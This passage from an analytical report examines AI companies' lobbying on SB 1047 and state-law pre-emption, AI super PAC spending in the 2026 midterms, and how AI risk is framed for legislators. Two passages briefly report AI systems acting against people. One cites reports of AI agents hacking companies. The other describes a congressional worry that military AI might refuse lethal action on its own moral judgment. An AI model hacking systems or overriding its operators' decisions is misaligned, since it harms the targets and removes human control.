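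The clearest effect of lobbying came in August, when legislators weakened the bill. Anthropic had written in July that it would support the bill only with changes. As Anthropic had asked, the amended version dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Wiener, the bill's author, said that the changes responded to Anthropic and others in the industry. This is better evidence of influence than most, because the changes matched an earlier request and Wiener gave the reason for them. Still, other critics had made similar requests, so Anthropic may not have been decisive. After the amendments, the company said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

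Both houses passed the amended bill by large majorities despite lobbying by opponents, who included Google, OpenAI and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, attributes the veto to pressure from politicians and industry.

Industry lobbying plausibly contributed to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, but there are other explanations. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than on whether they were used in dangerous settings, and that smaller models could be just as harmful. Some academics and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also criticised the bill. A governor of California also has reasons to protect a major local industry even without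 being lobbied. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what Newsom intended before the companies approached him.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the veto doesn't show that he was unconcerned. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. If lobbying influenced Newsom in 2024, it probably changed which rules he would accept more than how seriously he took the risk.

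### Attempts to override state laws

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on AI. Companies have an interest in it because complying with one set of rules is cheaper than complying with fifty, and cheaper still if the national rules are weak. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. OpenAI had made its request before then, so lobbying may have helped put the ban on the agenda. But many Republicans already favoured less regulation and feared losing ground to China. The House vote is also weak evidence of members' views on AI, because the ban was a short passage in an enormous tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it.

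The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups had opposed it. AI companies were divided. Dario Amodei argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt, and Anthropic lobbied on the bill's AI provisions, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Anthropic spent $910,000 on all its lobbying that quarter, compared with $620,000 for OpenAI's commercial arm and $790,000 for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

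Anthropic's spending is unlikely to explain such a lopsided vote. Governors and attorneys general were defending their states' powers, and Republican senators had reasons to listen to them. The margin also exaggerates the opposition, because senators voted after a compromise had collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it. Still, companies that wanted the ban could not get it through Congress, even with White House support.

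Supporters tried again in late 2025, seeking to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but failed. In an executive order signed on 11 December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the companies got less than they had wanted from Congress.

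Lobbyists had far fewer people to persuade in the White House than in Congress, and some of those people may have already agreed with them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was a technology investor who already opposed heavy regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, joined a White House advisory council on AI in 2026. Issue One presents his appointment as evidence of the industry's influence, but Trump had already signed the order by then, so the appointment can't have caused it. The order and the appointment may both have resulted from the administration's existing sympathy for the industry.

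The European Union is only partly comparable, because it already had an AI law when companies began asking for weaker rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act and data protection law. Of the 138 participants in five preparatory workshops, 114 represented companies and 9 represented civil society groups. LobbyControl argues that the package closely matches the industry's demands. However, the Commission might have proposed much of it even if the workshops had been better balanced. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the AI Act in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, and the Trump administration was also pressing for weaker rules.

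### Whether companies stress catastrophe to win favourable rules

Critics also make almost the opposite accusation, that AI companies want regulation and frighten politicians to get it. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* set out the argument in late 2023. Large companies can afford compliance departments, while start-ups and developers who release their models freely cannot, so strict licensing would protect the large companies from competition. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction for this reason. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought sincere campaigners might be helping them by accident. Sacks made a similar accusation against Amodei in August 2026.

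Some facts fit the accusation. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That month, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staff member, suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. Such a law would cost the company little but force its competitors to spend money.

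But in 2024, most leaders of the largest technology companies did not encourage fear of extinction, which counts against the idea that their companies gained from it. Obsolete reviewed public statements by the heads of the most valuable technology companies and found that only Elon Musk explicitly said AI could cause extinction. Zuckerberg, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the idea. Altman and Amodei had also begun to sound more optimistic as their companies grew. This evidence predates September 2026, when several company heads called for a slowdown, so it can't establish what they wanted by then.

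SB 1047 was a better test than speeches because it would have turned the warnings into binding rules. It applied to the most expensive models, so it would have mainly burdened large companies rather than start-ups. Google and OpenAI opposed it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, concludes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage.

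Most of Wei's experts worried about the reverse problem, that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation to limit competition, and two of them doubted that this applied to AI. One said that training runs costing a billion dollars already kept competitors out. The other said that companies had no market to protect because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business. That was reasonable in early 2024, but some companies now have billions of dollars in revenue to protect. More recent research still emphasises resistance to rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* that a dominant message was that regulation stifles innovation, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

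Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 gives each side some evidence. *Politico* published the confidential text in October, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft did not require organisations that evaluate AI models to have a licence, and it allowed the government to block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A company trying to shut out competitors would probably have asked for stricter and more expensive requirements.

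But the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic, like its competitors, could benefit from a mild national law that replaces stricter state ones. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Wei and colleagues had noted in 2024 that many companies supported regulation in public but much less in private. The draft could be an example of this, or Anthropic may have proposed what it thought a divided Congress would pass. Its executives' warnings could be sincere in either case.

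Public fear could lead to regulatory capture even if no company exaggerated the danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that anxious voters push legislators to act quickly on a technology they don't understand. The legislators then turn to people who do understand it, many of whom work for AI companies. By this argument, growing public concern makes it harder for companies to prevent a law but gives them more influence over its details. Anthropic had that kind of influence on SB 1047, a bill started by campaigners, when it helped to rewrite it through amendments. The bill's veto fits less well with the claim that public concern makes laws harder to prevent, because the companies that opposed the bill got the result they wanted.

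## Election spending by AI companies and their opponents

In August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, technology investors and executives launched a political network to influence which legislators were elected. Rivals who wanted stricter rules soon formed their own. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million spent by AI groups on 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections.

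Advertising on this scale might change what voters think of AI. It might also change who wins, and so how worried members of Congress are about the technology. Sitting politicians who see a colleague attacked might drop their own AI proposals, even if the attack changes no votes.

### The rival groups

Most of the money passed through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. The network funds Think Big, a super PAC that supports Democrats, and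 American Mission, a super PAC that supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, pays for advertisements about policy.

Public First, which is unrelated to the British polling firm of the same name, wants stronger safeguards. Its co-founder Brad Carson is a former Democratic congressman. It too has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Both receive money from a nonprofit, Public First Action, to which Anthropic has given $40 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The contest is therefore partly among AI companies and their backers, and Public First opposes Leading the Future rather than the industry.

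*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The group had nevertheless passed about $24 million to its super PACs by early November. The condition may matter little in practice, because the group can cover its other costs with Anthropic's money and spend other donors' money on campaigns.

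Meta formed its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, and concentrated on state elections. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on those elections. White's total covers only Congress, so it excludes this spending.

### Money pledged, raised and spent

Published totals for these groups differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. In January 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS reported that the main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. The larger figure included nonprofits, which report their income only once a year and don't have to name their donors.

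The affiliated super PACs' filings account for little of the gap. Think Big reported receiving $5.5 million and American Mission $5.25 million, but $10 million of that came from Leading the Future. Counting each dollar once, the three committees had raised about $51 million. The remaining $74 million may have gone to nonprofits, or donors may have promised it but not yet paid. Donors had probably promised at least some of it, because by the autumn of 2026 Koltai found $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and their investment firm in the filings.

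Transfers also inflate reported spending. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by then, but $40 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission, which reported the same money again when they bought advertisements. In the table, the pledges come from NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, the April total from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the total for all donors from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

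| Amount | Whose money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | Leading the Future | Pledged for the midterms |
| $50 million | Public First | Pledged for the midterms |
| $125 million | Leading the Future, affiliates and nonprofits | Raised in the second half of 2025, by the network's own account |
| $50.3 million | Leading the Future's main committee | Raised in 2025, from its federal filing |
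| Over $140 million | Leading the Future and affiliates | Raised by April 2026, by the network's own account |
| About $52 million | Leading the Future's main committee | Paid out by the autumn of 2026, mostly to affiliates |
| Over $180 million | AI companies and leading figures in the industry | Given to super PACs and nonprofits by September 2026 |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | Spent for or against candidates for Congress by 3 November 2026 |

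The last row is the best measure of what voters could have seen from super PACs, though it omits the nonprofits' policy advertisements. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank at the end, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

White found that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The gap comes from a single Democratic primary in New York, where the two networks spent against each other. That race accounted for nearly half of the Democratic share, and without it the two parties' totals were roughly equal.

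### What the advertisements were about

Many of the advertisements never mentioned AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks adapted their messages to local political loyalties. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" (President Trump's movement) and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First also ran advertisements for and against Trump, depending on the audience.

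KION reports that another advertisement for Gober mentioned "promoting American technology investment" in a race against China, but did not mention AI directly. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same pattern in Texas, where American Mission was the largest AI-related spender by mid-March.

Few voters choose a candidate based on AI, so an advertiser trying to elect a friendly candidate gains more by talking about Trump or immigration. Viewers had no way of knowing that these ads had anything to do with AI, so much of the $79 million can't have changed what people think about it.

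Build American AI is the main exception, since its purpose is to talk about policy. At the end of August 2026 it had about $50 million and was starting a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). If it spent all of that, its advertisements could have reached a large audience with a message about AI. But the campaign began months after most voters had turned against local data centres, so at best it could have slowed or reversed that shift.

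It is also hard to find out how the super PACs divided their money between television, online video and leaflets. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a Campaign Legal Center complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission broke disclosure rules. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two companies that were registered in Delaware on the same day and used mail centres as their addresses. By late October the network had paid such companies more than $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Paying through these companies hides who made the advertisements, whether or not it breaks the rules.

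### How much advertising usually changes

Experiments on earlier elections suggest that one more advertisement rarely sways voters much. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. They ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people, randomly assigning some to watch a political advertisement and others to watch an unrelated one. On average, the political advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

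If 0.7% of all voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 1.4 points. In South Carolina, where AI groups made their largest investment in a competitive general election, their candidate lost by 4.4 points. Real voters see many advertisements rather than one, so the total effect could be larger, but they also see the other side's advertisements.

Field experiments give an even smaller estimate for general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments with nine of their own, mostly on canvassing, phone calls and mail. The average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before election day.

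Primaries differ from general elections because all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't rely on party labels and may know little else about them. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries. The AI groups spent most of their money on primaries, including $50.7 million from the two main networks by Sledge's count, so the research on general elections doesn't prove that they wasted it.

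Neither study measured opinions about an industry or a technology. Advertisements about AI might have larger effects than advertisements about a famous presidential candidate, because people's views of AI are less settled. The experiments with news articles about AI found larger changes in opinion, but their participants read several hundred words about AI, while most viewers of the super PACs' advertisements heard nothing about it.

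### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in late 2025. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and a former engineer at the data company Palantir, had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. He was running in a crowded Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where the incumbent was retiring.

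The network's first advertisement attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI. Later ones dealt with immigration. One from Think Big, quoted by NBC News, began "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left the company, Palantir, because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, had donated to the network behind the advertisement. Jobs and Democracy replied that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. By then AI regulation was no longer the main subject of these advertisements, and both sides were arguing about issues that mattered to Democratic primary voters in Manhattan.

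Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

Bores's defeat does not show that $8.1 million ended his campaign or that $15 million failed to save it, because nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race. He might have lost by more without Public First's help, or the two sets of advertisements might have cancelled each other out. Groups outside the two networks also spent about $17 million, and Lasher had strengths of his own. Frequent polls in the district could have shown whether support for Bores dropped when each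 advertisement began, but so many ran at once that their effects would still have been hard to separate.

Stan notes that Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so the defeat wasn't a vote against regulation. Leading the Future kept one author of AI legislation out of Congress but got another supporter of AI safety instead. The network failed if it wanted a friendlier member from that district, but the attempt may still have been worthwhile if it wanted to show other legislators the political risk of writing an AI law.

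### The record in November 2026

Groups can make their record look impressive by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which reported winning 86 of its 93 races. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backed the same 74 favourites and chose candidates at random in the 18 competitive races would expect to win about 90% overall.

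Leading the Future followed the same strategy in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, so its overall win rate would reveal little about whether its money affected the results. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White found that 72% of the money went to competitive contests, but that figure also includes cryptocurrency groups and primaries.

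Competitive races are more informative. The table combines figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). R and D stand for Republican and Democrat, and a dash means neither article lists any spending.

| Race | Leading the Future and other pro-industry groups | Public First and others wanting stronger rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
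| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Manny Rutinel (D) |
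| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

The pro-industry side won one of its four races, and its opponents won three of their five. Democrats won six of the seven contests, so a candidate's party predicts the results better than the source of the money. Ricketts was the only Republican backed by either network to win a close race. A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans in Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

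The race in Florida's 25th district was the closest to a direct contest between the networks. Public First's side spent more than three times as much as the other side and lost by five points. But this was one race in a good year for Democrats, and Moskowitz was the incumbent, so the result can't show that the money was useless.

Losing after heavy spending doesn't prove that the spending backfired either. Groups tend to spend most when their candidate is struggling, so heavy spending is associated with defeat even if every advertisement helps a little. Graham might have lost South Carolina by more without the industry's money.

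A widely noticed finding about legislators' records has a similar problem. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That would be striking if only half of House Republicans were boosters, but not if most were. The losers should be compared with Republicans who won in similar districts.

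### Whether the money frightened politicians

The cryptocurrency industry gave AI companies reason to think that politicians would yield to the threat of election spending against them. In 2024 the industry spent over $130 million, including about $40 million on the Ohio race in which Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, publicly took credit for his defeat, and Congress then passed laws the industry wanted. Leading the Future set out to repeat Fairshake's success, and one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, had advised Fairshake.

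Even this precedent is ambiguous. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024, and many of them already favoured lighter rules for cryptocurrency, so the laws might have passed even if no legislator had feared Fairshake. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that Fairshake's influence depended on legislators' fear and will now shrink.

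Deterrence is difficult to detect because its main effect is that legislators don't introduce bills they otherwise would have. Members of Congress still introduced dozens of AI bills, so the threat of hostile advertising can't have deterred all of them. It may have weakened some of those bills or kept other members from cosponsoring them. Interviews with legislators who abandoned a proposal would reveal more than a count of bills. Comparing state legislators' proposals before and after the attacks on Bores would also help. The evidence for deterrence would be stronger if legislators who expected to run for Congress became more cautious than those who didn't.

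Public First was formed partly to prevent this kind of fear. Carson told NOTUS that candidates should not have to worry about "the Death Star" arriving at their door when they discuss AI policy. If the threats and the protection are both credible, their effects may cancel out, so the lack of a visible effect wouldn't mean that neither had one. A legislator looking at Bores's campaign could reasonably remember either the $8.1 million spent against him or the $15 million spent supporting him.

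By the autumn, the AI industry's behaviour suggested that it was at least as worried about voters as politicians were about its money. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although its network had $34 million available. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have been saving money to influence the next Congress. Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

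Candidates also showed little sign of fearing the industry's money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democratic campaigns and their allies in 136 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It puts the cost at about $60 million. Tech Oversight's earlier count found only two Democratic advertisements that mentioned large technology companies from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns for stricter rules, and the two counts may not be fully comparable because the newer one also includes AI and data centres, but no plausible difference in definition would explain so large an increase. The candidates who attacked the industry may, however, have been those with the least to lose.

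### Whether the money made AI a bigger issue

Bores told The Intercept after his defeat that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. The suggestion is reasonable, although a losing candidate has an obvious reason to make it. News organisations covered the primary as a battle over AI even when the advertisements were about immigration, so voters could learn about the fight over AI from the coverage.

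The money also became a subject for advertisements. In South Carolina, Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and presented her as more interested in the president's data centre than in the cost of living. Newsweek reports that Graham was among the largest recipients of AI money. The industry had avoided mentioning AI, but its spending gave opponents a reason to bring it up. Tech Oversight estimates that critical advertisements totalled $60 million, not far below the $79 million that AI groups spent, and a larger share of the critical advertisements probably discussed technology. In many places, voters may have heard more about AI from the industry's critics than from the industry.

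However, Democrats had other reasons to take up the subject. Opposition to local data centres was strong before the super PACs did most of their spending, and it fitted into a campaign about the cost of living, the theme of many of the advertisements that Tech Oversight found. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some Democratic victories to anger about data centres, which candidates could have used without any AI super PACs. The industry's money made the attack more personal, but voters would probably have been receptive to it anyway.

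The spending is an even weaker explanation for the national trend in concern. It came too late to explain the rise in 2023, and AI groups were active in races for only about one in seven of the seats up for election in 2026. Comparing polls in those places with polls elsewhere could show whether the spending made AI more salient there. The comparison would have to account for how the groups chose races, since people in districts that attract AI money may already be arguing about AI.

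In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future supported Buckhout in the Republican primary, where advertising has the best chance of working, and she won the nomination. In the general election, an advertisement attacked her for being backed by an AI super PAC. The Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent more against her than Leading the Future had spent for her, and she lost by about three points. Leading the Future's spending may have helped her win the nomination but also given her opponents a reason to attack her in the general election.

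## How AI risk is presented to policymakers

Most legislators are not AI specialists, so they rely on advisers to tell them what the technology might do, and those advisers choose which dangers to describe. A legislator who hears mainly about cyberattacks will probably want different laws from one who hears mainly about chatbots harming teenagers, even if both are equally worried.

### Who advises officials

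Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s during a push for smaller government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that company-sponsored briefings now fill much of the gap, with messages that suit the companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. The first person to advise such an office has a good chance of deciding what it does about AI.

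Companies tend to talk to policymakers about innovation and foreign competition. Government testing institutes focus on dangers they can measure in a model, such as its ability to help with a cyberattack, and say less about unemployment. Scientific reports cover a wider range of risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy, but makes no specific policy recommendations. At the highest level, companies and scientists compete for policymakers' attention. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how, within about six weeks in 2026, AI executives joined G7 leaders at their table and a United Nations scientific panel presented its first report to a meeting of all member states.

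Programmes such as the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technical experts in congressional offices, where they can help staff judge what lobbyists tell them. Some critics say these programmes too often have links to the technology industry. The British government offers people from industry year-long secondments, which bring in expertise but raise the same worry.

Hearings and roundtables also let legislators voice their own fears. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April where one member worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about fake pornography, and a third feared that military AI might block lethal action on moral grounds.

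Legislators trust some sources of advice on AI more than others. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked 129 American state legislators to rank seven of them. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, however, legislators in both parties ranked academics second on average.

### The policies that each presentation favours

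The table compares five common ways of presenting AI risk. It shows only tendencies, since a skilled advocate can use a popular fear to argue for almost any policy.

| Presentation | Policies it makes seem natural | What it tends to push aside |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Bans on superintelligence, emergency shutdown powers, international limits | Discrimination and other harms from existing systems |
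| National security | Government testing of models, work with defence and intelligence agencies | Bias, free speech, effects on jobs |
| Competition with China | Export controls, research funding, faster construction of data centres | Safety rules that might slow domestic companies |
| Harm to children and workers | Age checks for chatbots, retraining | Dangers that have no identifiable victims yet |
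| Consumer protection | Notices, consent, audits of automated decisions | Dangers that arise before a company sells a product |

Competition with China can be used to justify strict rules for foreigners and weak ones at home. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly wanted an AI agency and a government safety test, while some in the industry warned that such rules could put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Schiff's *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022) found that early American policy discussions paid considerable attention to ethics, but already partly absorbed it into concerns about innovation and geopolitical competition.

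Laws on AI risk may be easiest to pass when the risk is presented as harm to children. When Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff in April 2026 which measures were likely to pass, 43% said protections for children online and 11% said a federal AI framework. Narrow bills are usually easier to pass, though, so presentation may not explain the whole gap. Legislators can also pursue both kinds of law at once. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill to shield children from chatbots and another on evaluating advanced AI.

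The incidents of summer 2026 made it easier to present loss of control as an ordinary security problem. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws, called reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" and said that essential systems were at risk. Officials who find extinction far-fetched can still worry about risks to systems such as the power grid. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI's strategy by then included lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

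In state legislatures, presenting a bill differently can win votes and also change what the law does. Jacobson and colleagues studied four laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, supporters began to stress that nobody could see how it worked. The bill then passed unanimously, but only after legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias.

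Two Colorado bills provide a second comparison. Supporters of a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI presented it as a measure against discrimination, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, supporters of a facial recognition bill raised discrimination as only one of several problems, and the bill won some Republican support. However, six academics backed the second bill and none had testified on the first, so the witnesses may have mattered as much as the argument. The argument may not fully explain the Idaho votes either, since some legislators there may have changed their votes because the bill demanded less.

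### From AI safety to AI security

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the interior ministry.

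Critics objected that the institute, the government's main centre for testing AI, no longer focused on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with these harms. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) replied that his department was addressing bias through other programmes.

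Loss of control was still presented as a risk after the change of name. Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* as a warning that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that the government could not ignore such risks. In this case, presenting AI risk as a security issue pushed aside an everyday harm but not the potentially catastrophic risk of losing control.

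It is less clear how much the new name changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new name described existing priorities. Kyle also wrote that the change matched public expectations, but gave no evidence for this. Fortune (2025) noted that his language resembled the American position at that week's Paris summit, so diplomacy may have influenced the wording.

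The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed in a similar way a year later, when Bengio and colleagues left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The renamed institute helps run the report's secretariat, but that isn't evidence that it caused the change. The writers had full control of the content and wanted to complement the United Nations panel, which has a broader remit. They also kept a chapter on jobs, which a report purely about security would probably have omitted.

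### An experiment with stories and expertise

Case studies can't separate the effect of how a risk is presented from the effects of everything else that happens in a legislature. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, came closer with a preregistered field experiment. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, each combining one of three kinds of content with one of two subjects.

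| Content | Competition between countries | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Story | For example, growing rivalry between the United States and China | For example, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
| Expert information | Neutral facts and a fact sheet | Neutral facts and a fact sheet |
| Comparison group | Background on the think tank | Background on the think tank |

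The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers measured whether recipients clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

Engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information than in the comparison group, and 34% higher among those that received a story. The two subjects produced equal engagement, whatever the legislator's party. Offices responded more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

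Those percentages are relative to the comparison group. If 10% of that group had engaged, for example, the figure would have been 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two would be 1.9 points, three times the difference. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that stories work better than expertise, but it does suggest that either works better than an email about the organisation that sent it.

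Schiff and Schiff measured engagement with emails, so their results can't show whether anyone became more worried about AI or voted differently. People may click on a story because it worries them, because they are curious or because they doubt it, and the person clicking may be an assistant. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, and neither of their two subjects was extinction.

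Many legislators never open such messages. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that 46% of roughly 3,000 state legislators opened none of the five emails about science that researchers sent them in summer 2020. Party can also affect whether legislators open an email. In an experiment with 6,509 state legislators, *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) found that figures on what childhood trauma costs the legislator's own state made only Democrats more likely to open an email about it. Both parties responded similarly to the AI emails in 2021, but that may have changed, as Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI policy has since become more partisan.

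### What officials think about AI

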